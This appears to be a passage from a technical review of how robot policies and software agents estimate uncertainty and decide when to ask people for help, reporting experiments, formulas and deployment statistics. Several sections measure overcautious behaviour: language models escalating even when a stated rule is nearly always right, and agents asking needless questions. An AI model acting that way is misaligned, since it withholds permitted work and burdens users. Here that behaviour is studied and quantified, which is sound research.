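The figures average 80% for diffusion loss, 49% for the ensemble and 50% for *ThriftyDAgger*, and calling at random would give 50%. Part of this gap may come from the thresholds, because all the methods used the same percentile on a given task, which may not suit an ensemble.

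The two pushing experts turned the block in opposite directions, and the ensemble missed 71% of failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts' different paths made variance high throughout the training data, which made unfamiliar situations harder to detect. Differences between correct movements can therefore cause missed failures as well as needless calls for help, because they raise a threshold based on that data. Diffusion loss caught every failure in this task but also led to calls in 48% of successful runs. The researchers had lowered its threshold to the 90th percentile for this task, which probably explains some of those calls.

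The expert's interventions also became training data. After the last round of training, the plugging policy succeeded without help in 84% of attempts with *Diff-DAgger* and 47% with *ThriftyDAgger*. Training on an equal number of ordinary demonstrations gave 49%, so *ThriftyDAgger*'s choice of when to call the expert had added nothing. On a real robot, the policy trained with *Diff-DAgger* succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at stacking and 19 of 20 at putting bread in a toaster, compared with 12 and 16 for ordinary demonstrations.

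### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar moments

An ensemble can avoid treating valid variety as disagreement if it compares whole distributions of movements instead of single samples. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards a movement. The method compares the velocities that two policies predict at points between the noise and the movement. If both policies go left half the time and right half the time, the velocities match and the disagreement is low.

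Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested velocity disagreement on a vision-language-action model, a policy that also takes an instruction in words. They also proposed a score that takes less computation and needs only one policy. It measures how far the policy's internal representation of the scene is from those of the training demonstrations. Using simulated household tasks from LIBERO, they ranked 500 starting situations by uncertainty and handed the most uncertain to a better-trained policy. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, velocity disagreement scored 0.48, two versions of the single-policy score scored 0.50 and 0.51, and entropy over sampled movements scored 0.29.

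Counting the demonstrations for each task scored 0.52 on its own, so the uncertainty scores mostly identified tasks with few demonstrations. When the researchers ranked situations within each task, the best score was 0.11. This limit was partly due to chance, because after extra demonstrations, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation. The scores can help decide which tasks need a supervisor, but they don't predict well which attempts at a familiar task will fail.

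### Brief doubts that an average hides

Some vision-language-action models output movements as tokens, so the entropy of their predictions is easy to compute. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, describes each step with seven numbers (six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper) and chooses each from 256 values. A common uncertainty score is the average entropy over all seven numbers and all steps.

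Averaging entropy over a whole run can hide a short period of high uncertainty, a problem that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the averaging trap in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. Suppose a robot takes 500 steps, and its entropy is 1 bit except for 60 steps at 3 bits, when it fumbles a grasp and drops the cup. Its average is 1.24 bits, so this run would look less risky than a successful one with a steady 1.4 bits. On LIBERO's long tasks, average entropy predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, although it reached 0.845 on a set of short tasks about spatial relations.

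Taking the single highest value was even worse than averaging, because successful runs also have brief, harmless spikes. Tang and colleagues instead averaged entropy over a sliding window and used the highest average. In the example, a 60-step window gives 3 bits for the failed run and 1.4 for the successful one. The sliding window raised the AUROC on the long tasks to 0.699. Giving more weight to moments when the arm kept reversing direction raised it to 0.738, and tuning the weights of the seven numbers on labelled runs raised it to 0.838. The tuning gave most weight to the gripper and often to vertical motion, which fits failures that happen during grasping and lifting. Settings tuned on the spatial tasks still gave 0.715 on the long tasks.

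The researchers scored complete runs, and no robot asked for help. If failed runs lasted longer, their maximum was taken over more windows, so run length could explain some of the gain. A windowed score can still be computed while the robot moves, unlike an average over the finished run.

### A learned predictor against action entropy

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot ask an expert to take over. The robot looks up relevant demonstrations at each step and uses them as examples. A small added network predicts how far the robot's planned movement is from what an expert would do. If the prediction is above a threshold, the expert acts for that step. To choose the threshold, the researchers ran a set of calibration tasks at each candidate value, kept the values with few enough failures to pass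 a statistical test, and picked the one of these that led to the fewest requests.

The table gives averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks with one of the three models they tested. The expert was another trained policy.

| How the robot decides when to ask | Tasks completed | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Visual distance from the demonstrations it looked up | 68.1% | 59.6% |
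| Action entropy | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Learned predictor | 72.0% | 49.0% |

With the learned predictor, the robot completed more tasks than with action entropy, and its request rate was about ten percentage points lower. For the same amount of help, choosing when to ask raised task completion by 6.5 points over asking at random. The robot still asked at half of all steps to gain 9.2 points. On the long tasks, it completed only 43% despite asking at 66% of steps, a rate no human supervisor could sustain for long.

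The predictor may also trigger unnecessary requests for help when several movements are safe, because it is trained on the distance between the robot's planned movement and one expert's movement. If the expert goes left of the vase and the robot plans to go right, the distance is large even though both paths are safe. Liu and colleagues also added the expert's corrections to the stored demonstrations. Over several rounds, the robot succeeded more often and requested help less often, but the threshold needed recalibrating after each update.

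### Predicting failure while there is time to act

Römer and colleagues built FIPER, which combines two warning scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the observations are. A network learns to copy the outputs of a second, random network on scenes from successful runs, and it copies them poorly on scenes unlike those. The second score is the entropy of sampled action chunks, computed in bins as in the vase example. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums are high, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and entropy can rise briefly in a successful run.

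The researchers tested five tasks, including stacking blocks in any of six arrangements, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. Accuracy averaged 78%, with failures and successes weighted equally, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. Entropy alone reached 74% and unfamiliarity alone 67%. On average, the alarm came 30% of the way through the time allowed, early enough for a person to step in. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose each method's window and threshold type using results from the same tasks.

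Requiring both warnings caught 91% of failures and left 65% of successful runs uninterrupted. Accepting either warning caught every failure but left only 5% of successful runs uninterrupted. The thresholds came from successful runs only, because causing failures on purpose can damage a robot. With only that data, conformal prediction can limit false alarms but not missed failures, and the best-performing type of threshold didn't guarantee even the limit on false alarms. A stricter type with that guarantee left 84% of successful runs uninterrupted but caught only 72% of failures.

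### Choosing what kind of help to request

A person can help by pressing a button to choose a path, by correcting one aspect of the motion or by steering the whole arm. Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, estimate how much entropy would remain after each kind of help and choose the one with the highest value:

value = weight × (highest entropy − remaining entropy) / (highest entropy − lowest entropy)

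The weight is lower for help that takes more effort. In the study with people, the weight was 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice between paths, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for steering. The table applies three of these weights to the vase example, using a simplified scale on which entropy runs from 0 to 3 bits and steering removes all the entropy.

| Sampled movements | No help | Choose a side | Steer the arm |
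|---|---|---|---|
| One path | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Left or right | 0.67 | **0.95** | 0.86 |
| Spread evenly | 0.00 | 0.32 | **0.86** |

Choosing a side removes all the uncertainty for the robot with two clear paths, but only 1 of the 3 bits for the robot with evenly spread samples, so the second robot asks the person to steer.

In a trial with ten people, a robot arm without a camera picked up a workpiece, fitted it into a holder and dropped it in a red or blue bin. The person could see the colour and positions that the robot could not. The comparison method asked the person to steer whenever the variance was above a threshold. Everyone completed the task with both methods, but *REALM* needed significantly less time and human input, and seven people preferred it. The researchers had struggled to find a variance threshold that reliably detected the choice of bin without causing needless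 requests.

The robot needed the person's answer about the bins but would not need one about the vase. *REALM* treats both cases alike because it measures how much help reduces entropy, not how much harm it prevents. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge that demonstrations with several valid paths can cause needless requests, but argue that their method at least keeps the effort small.

### Policies that have lost one of the right movements

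All these methods assume that a policy's samples include the movements it learned from people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* that this is often false. They trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block through 180 degrees, which works equally well clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained equal numbers of examples in each direction. Yet on average a policy turned the block the same way in 97.6% of its runs, and eight of the ten did so in all 50. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, where either arm would do, the policy always used the same arm.

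The demonstrations still contained both directions. When the researchers calculated the noise-removal steps directly from the demonstrations, without a trained network, the results split about evenly between the two. The researchers attribute the collapse to the random pairing of movements with noise in training. Once noise is added, the two directions look alike, and the network's best guess is their average. The network has to learn to separate them as the noise is removed. If it learns this too weakly, small chance effects in training push nearly every sample in the same direction.

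A collapsed policy has almost no entropy over directions, but this does not show that only one direction is right or that the chosen one is safe. Suppose the policy at the vase always goes left, and somebody puts a box there. The samples may still agree on going left, and no method of grouping them can recover the path on the right, because it never appears. In an ensemble, two collapsed policies may disagree completely when both are right, because different training runs settled on different directions. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks whether successive plans agree, and also measures how far the policy's internal state is from its training data so that it can catch failures in which the movements look consistent.

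Zhang and colleagues reduced the collapse by pairing each movement in a batch with nearby noise, so that different starting noise leads to different movements. On the T-shaped block, the share of runs that took the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35%. The humanoid used each arm half the time, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other. In a simulated task with four valid movements, the retrained policy recovered the one that the ordinary policy had lost, but that movement succeeded only 40% of the time. A threshold on the spread of samples, set for the collapsed policy, would make the retrained robot defer far more often, even where both of its movements work.

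## Software agents that ask the user: experiments and records of use

The robot trials mostly relied on a helper who knew the right answer. Experiments with software agents usually do the same, except that a language model plays the user. They concentrate on requests that leave something out. Most follow the same design:

1. Take a task with a complete description and an automatic test of success, such as a bug report with tests that a correct repair must pass.
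2. Remove some of the information from the description.
3. Give the complete description to a second language model, which plays the user.
4. Let the agent put questions to this simulated user and do the task.
5. Test the result, count the questions and check how many asked for the missing information.

To measure how much an agent could gain by asking questions, researchers can run it once with the complete task description and once with details missing and no answers. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) started from the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote each report three times, each time leaving out certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the expected behaviour. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, a coding agent's success rate was 43.8% with the complete description and 23.7% without the missing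 information, so good questions could recover about 20 percentage points.

Testing the finished program cannot distinguish an informed choice from a lucky guess, so researchers also score the agent's questions. In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), the request was to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. A Qwen model first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the order. CodeLlama-70B sorted by ID in ascending order without asking anything.

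### What a simulated user cannot show

A simulated user answers at once and never gets tired of questions, so these experiments measure the benefit of asking but not the burden on a person. The number of questions is only a rough measure of that burden, because ten quick choices may bother somebody less than one question that requires a search through old emails.

Real users also may not know the answer to an agent's question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the original bug report contains the answer. Someone who files a short report may know much more than they wrote, or may have copied an error message without understanding it.

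Simulated users also make mistakes, though not necessarily the same ones as people. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a second model check each reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those first drafts were wrong. Without the check, at least 7% of the replies would have misled the agent. In *ClarEval*, a rule-based simulator and a language model judge agreed in 193 of 200 cases on whether a question had asked about the missing information, but that compares one program with another.

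The most serious limitation for measuring needless questions is that the complete description usually gives one value for each missing detail. If the original task says to sort by date, the simulated user asks for sorting by date, so a question about the order looks useful even where a real user would have been happy with any order.

### Coding agents that decide whether to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), another version of SWE-bench Verified with information removed, separates models' ability to detect missing information from their ability to use the user's answers. Models struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user on incomplete tasks, they performed up to 74% better than without interaction.

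*Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes a multi-agent system in which one part looks for missing information and another carries out the work. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of tasks in an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent, closing the gap with agents that had complete instructions. The two systems differ in their whole arrangement of agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking at better moments.

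The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Edwards and Schuster call its uncertainty well calibrated, but they use the term more loosely than usual, since an agent could ask more on complex tasks and still be far too confident on all of them.

*CONTRA* (2026) applies a test close to functional equivalence to the questions themselves. It collects many possible questions and keeps only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. For the invoices, it would keep a question about which date to use but drop one about whether to write a loop or a single command. Four coding agents, built on models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could ask up to five questions per task. With all four, *CONTRA* had a higher F1 score than the method of Edwards and Schuster, which often missed necessary questions. The F1 score is high only if an agent asks most of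 the necessary questions and few others.

### Whole projects from incomplete requests

Li and colleagues tested much larger tasks. They built 100 software projects from real jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent questions a simulated client until it decides to stop, then builds the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about the requirements, 512 in total across the 100 projects. Using a separate copy prevents these questions from giving hints to the agent that writes the code.

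The table gives the share of projects that passed every test, for two models that the researchers ran under three conditions.

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore recovered between half and two-thirds of the performance lost to missing information. Among the nine models in the main test, GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of projects, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. With 100 projects, these differences are within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tests and reference solutions, which may have favoured it.

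The agents could have asked more questions. When they chose to stop, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents could infer some of the rest from the project files or from partial answers. GPT-5.6 Luna met 83% of individual requirements, even though it completed only 49% of projects. But it scored higher when given the complete requirements, so it still lacked information that mattered.

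Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement, 3–6% of the agents' later answers about it were wrong. The basic deferral rule ignores such errors and so slightly overstates the benefit of asking. The experiment also did not test how agents decide whether to ask, because every agent had instructions to clarify important details before coding.

### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a run. They gave agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and prevented them from asking questions. A message from the user supplied the missing fact at a chosen point, such as after 10% or 50% of the number of actions the agent usually needed with complete instructions.

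They expected the value of information, V, to fall as the agent commits itself:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to step t that depend on the missing fact. Suppose an agent has taken 20 actions on a quarterly report, and for 15 of them it assumed calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. C is then 0.75, so an answer from the user at this point has at most 25% of its original value. The bound is for actions the agent cannot undo, such as sending an email. Edits to a file can often be undone.

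The next table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks take 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs take up to 121.

| Task and missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, the goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, the data source | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
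| Code repair, the goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, the data source | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at 10% of the run helped almost as much as learning it at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. According to the paper's summary, any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no clarification. The code-repair results contradict this, since supplying the missing fact raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points even at 90% of the run. A coding agent can go back and change its work, which may explain the difference.

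The samples are small. The fall from 78% to 50% represents a drop from 14 to 9 out of 18 pairings of task and model. Some code repairs went better with a late answer than with complete instructions, probably by chance. On a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents failed so often that timing made little difference.

Gulati and colleagues also ran three models for 100 sessions each on the company tasks, letting them ask the user questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had information missing, so GPT-5.2's rate does not by itself support the researchers' view that it asks too much. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, too few to tell which model asked better questions.

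Li and colleagues tested the timing of questions by letting agents ask them while coding, instead of only beforehand. The success rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. The researchers suggest that new answers became mixed up with earlier assumptions, some of which were already in the code.

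Both experiments support settling doubts about the request before starting work, but some doubts appear only after the agent has examined the material. For example, an agent may not discover that invoices have both a printed date and an arrival date until it opens one.

### Choosing questions from a tool's parameters

A tool's named parameters, such as a folder or a date, give the agent a definite list of things it could ask about, and the allowed values are often available to the software. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, built an agent that computes its uncertainty over these parameters.

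They separate specification uncertainty, which is about what the user wants, from model uncertainty, which is about what the language model predicts. Asking a model ten times whether a request is ambiguous mixes the two, because a weak model may overlook the ambiguity every time. Their agent, SAGE-Agent, instead has the model propose candidate tool calls and mark any argument it cannot determine as unknown. A fixed formula then gives each candidate a certainty, which is the product of one number per argument:

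- 1 if the argument has a value
- 1/n if it is unknown and has n allowed values
- 0.0001 if it is unknown and the possible values are unlimited, as with free text

An agent can use information from its surroundings to rule out possible values before it asks the user anything. If a user says to call Alex from work and only one of the two Alexes in the contact list has a work number, the agent does not need to ask which one the user means.

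The model next writes several possible questions, each tied to particular parameters. The agent scores a question q by how much the answer r would raise the certainty of the best candidate c, less a cost:

score(q) = E_r[ max_c π(c | r) ] − max_c π(c) − λ Σ n_a

The first two terms are the expected value of perfect information, which treats the user's answer as reliable. π(c) is the candidate's share of the total certainty. The cost term sums n_a, the number of times the agent has already asked about parameter a, over the parameters in the question, and λ is 0.5. The agent asks the question with the highest score, narrows the allowed values according to the answer, and repeats. It stops asking and acts when the best score falls below a tenth of the best candidate's certainty, when that certainty passes an upper threshold, or when it has used up its questions.

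Suppose a request leaves open two parameters of the tool for archiving invoices. One is whether to use the printed date or the arrival date, which determines which files move. The other is whether to move the files in order of name, size, date or supplier, which doesn't affect the final archive. There are 2 × 4 = 8 candidate calls, each with a certainty of 1/8.

| First question | Candidates left after the answer | Certainty of each | Score |
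|---|---|---|---|
| Which date? | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 |
| Which order? | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.375 |

The agent asks about the order first, because that parameter has more values. The answer leaves two candidates, and the question about the date scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent asks that too. The user answers two questions, but only the second answer affects the archive.

If the agent first merges candidates that leave the same files in the archive, it has two groups, each with a certainty of 0.5. An answer about the order leaves both groups at 0.5, so that question scores zero. An answer about the date raises one group to 1, so that question scores 0.5 and is the only one the agent asks. Suri and colleagues do not merge candidates by effect.

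The language model might fill in a default order instead of marking the order as unknown, which would avoid the needless question. But it might just as easily fill in the printed date. The formula assigns a certainty of 1 to any argument that has a value, even a guessed one, so the agent would then act without asking. The method therefore separates what the user wants from what the model predicts only to the extent that the model marks values as unknown instead of guessing them.

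The scores also leave out much of what a deferral rule needs. They treat all allowed values as equally likely, so when there are two, an 80% chance that the user means the printed date becomes 50%. They penalize repeated questions about a parameter but not the first. The calculation omits the harm from a wrong call, so the agent would ask the same questions before deleting the invoices as before copying them.

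Suri and colleagues tested the agent with a simulated user on requests about documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The researchers hid up to three arguments in each ambiguous request, while the complete requests contained everything the agent needed.

| Agent | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions per task | Correct calls, complete requests | Questions per task |
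|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that can ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Agent that also sees the allowed values | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent made slightly more correct calls than the agent that saw the allowed values, while asking about half as many questions. It asked fewer questions partly because it avoided repeating them, since raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18–27% and hardly changed the other results.

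SAGE-Agent still averaged about one question per task when nothing was missing, more than three-quarters of its average for ambiguous requests. It asked fewer questions overall, but it did not distinguish well between requests that needed a question and those that did not. Some of the questions it asked when nothing was missing may have been about the follow-up requests that many tasks included.

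### Training agents to ask better questions

A developer can also train a model to ask good questions instead of scoring each question while the agent works. Vijayvargiya and colleagues first measured which information coding agents need most. They predicted success from the kinds of information in each bug report, then used Shapley values to divide the credit for the predictions among those kinds. Error messages got the most credit, followed by details of how to make the repair, but the margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

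They then compared questions whose answers were in the original report with questions whose answers were not. Answerable questions, such as "What URL appears in the error message?", tended to be about things a user can observe. Few users could say which internal error-handling logic had failed.

The researchers trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask useful, answerable questions without repeating itself. A separate coding agent repaired 36.8% of the bugs using the answers to CLARITI's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's questions and 88% of the rate with complete reports. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Questions beyond a certain point often didn't help, because the answers added irrelevant material. GPT-5 had removed the information from the reports, judged which questions were answerable and played the user, so CLARITI may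 have learned to ask questions that suit GPT-5 better than they suit people.

Suri and colleagues used their certainty formula to weight rewards during training. A correct tool call earned more when its certainty was high, and a correct decision to ask earned more when certainty was low. They tested whether models chose correctly between calling a tool, asking, declining and answering directly. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% with the certainty weights and to 55.0% without them. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 62.9% with the weights and to 45.1% without them. These are the best of three training runs in each case.

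This reward has the same weakness as the formula, because an unknown argument lowers certainty whether or not its value matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a reward for questions that both reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool calls more reliable. The second condition is closer to what an agent needs because it depends on how the agent uses the answer.

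### How often a deployed agent stops, and why

The most detailed public record of agents asking real people is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, mainly between October 2025 and early 2026. In a typical turn, Claude Code worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty.

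A language model sorted the reasons for stopping and interrupting into groups. The table lists the most common.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
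| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly all the simulated-user experiments are about vague or incomplete requests, which account for only 13% of stops. In another 23%, the agent asks for a password or approval. Grouping actions by effect could not remove these stops, because the agent lacks access or permission and may already be sure what to do.

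The needless questions this method could prevent are most likely to be found among the 35% of stops that offered a choice between approaches. Some of these choices must have mattered to the user and others probably did not, but Anthropic did not measure how many there were of each. The share of all stops where the user would have found the approaches equivalent could therefore be anywhere from almost none to about a third.

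Comparing the results of two approaches would not always show whether the choice between them matters to the user. For example, an agent might offer to archive invoices with either a shell command or a Python script that moves exactly the same files. A user who wants the job done once would not care which one the agent used, but a user who has to maintain the code next year might know only Python.

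### What changes with experience

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product. If so, the figures partly reflect differences between people rather than changes in how each person used the agent.

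Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This decline is consistent with the rise in interruptions because it tracks one group over time, as both the models and the product improved, and counts interventions per session instead of per turn.

Anthropic also studied about a million individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but an agent that runs without step-by-step approval has to recognise these calls on its own.

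These figures come from one company's models and products, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic has since published a second study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people up to April 2026, but it is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work.

### Whether a pause was needed

A record of use contains the agent's question and the user's answer, but not what would have happened if the agent had continued without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode affect how often it stops. Training also affects how often it stops, because Anthropic puts its models in ambiguous situations during training and rewards them for pausing rather than assuming. Frequent questions may therefore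 reflect a learned habit as much as uncertainty about the task.

Interruptions are also an unclear measure of missed questions. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, the agent may have needed to ask for it earlier, or the user may have only just remembered it. If the agent makes a wrong assumption and nobody notices, nobody interrupts, and the session looks like a success.

Developers could learn more by recording, just before each question, the action the agent would take without an answer, and comparing it with the action it takes afterward. If both have the same effect, the answer changed nothing. Suppose this were true of 70 out of 100 questions. Those 70 would look needless in hindsight, but the agent could not have identified them beforehand. If it had never asked, it would have been wrong 30% of the time. If a mistake is four times as harmful as a question, carrying on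 would have done 1.2 times as much harm as asking. The agent would therefore have been right to ask all 100 questions, unless a better uncertainty score could have picked out some of the 70 in advance.

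## Checks on whether a deferral threshold holds

An agent that can ask for help has a deferral threshold even if nobody has set one, because it asks in some cases and not in others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this built-in threshold in eight language models. The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

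The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and used it to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows how many times worse a mistake would have to be than a question for that accuracy to be the best threshold, calculated with Chow's rule.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Matching cost ratio |
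|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so values above that come from extending the line past the data. They mean that the model tended to escalate even when the rule was nearly always right. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a developer who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would get a far more cautious agent with the same prompt. Caution did not vary consistently with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

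### Prompts and training that change the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the sentence about accuracy and finding which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. The estimates were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loans and as much as 27 too high on some decisions about toxic comments. Individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

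The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table gives the share of decisions that matched this threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not mentioned | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

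Stating the costs hardly helped the Qwen model unless it also reasoned before deciding. Even with both changes, about a fifth of its decisions were wrong.

The researchers got better results by fine-tuning the Qwen model to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. When the prompt no longer stated an accuracy, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model did the same arithmetic with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48–68% of the time. The model had learned to apply the deferral rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, which an agent about to archive invoices would have to do because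 its prompt doesn't state that figure.

### Setting a threshold from recorded runs

A developer can instead set the threshold on a score the agent computes itself. *ReDAct* does this with a small model that passes a step to a larger one when it is unsure of its choice.

The researchers tested this on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each run could last up to 50 steps. To set the threshold, they recorded 100 runs by the small model alone and chose the value that the model's uncertainty exceeded an average of five times per run. The threshold therefore limits how much help the agent uses but does not limit how often it is wrong.

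The table gives results for Qwen3-80B with GPT-5.2 as the larger model. The uncertainty score is perplexity, which is sequence likelihood averaged over length.

| How the agent chose actions | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Handing over at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Handing over when perplexity was high | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
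| Larger model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

On the household tasks, handing over about 15% of steps matched the larger model at roughly a third of its cost. On MiniGrid, it closed most of the gap to the larger model. Much of the benefit came from having any help at all, since random handovers supplied 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained on the household tasks. The other 3.8 points are within the margin of error, although uncertainty-based handover beat random handover in every pairing of models.

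The researchers also had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as helpful or not, accepting any reasonable way of searching for an object. The AUROC for predicting these labels was 0.710 for average token entropy, 0.704 for sequence likelihood, 0.684 for perplexity and 0.665 for semantic entropy. The agent had to copy its action from a list of permitted commands, so there was little harmless variation for semantic entropy to remove, as with single tool calls. Perplexity ranked steps slightly worse than the other two single-sample scores but led to the highest success rates, so choosing a score by AUROC alone would have led to a different choice.

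The researchers aimed for five handovers per run, but the uncertainty scores produced only 2.9 to 3.7 on the household tasks. They had set the threshold using runs without the larger model, and when that model took over, its actions changed the situations the small model faced afterwards. Missing the target did little harm here because the agent only used less help than planned. A threshold meant to keep errors below some limit could fail for the same reason.

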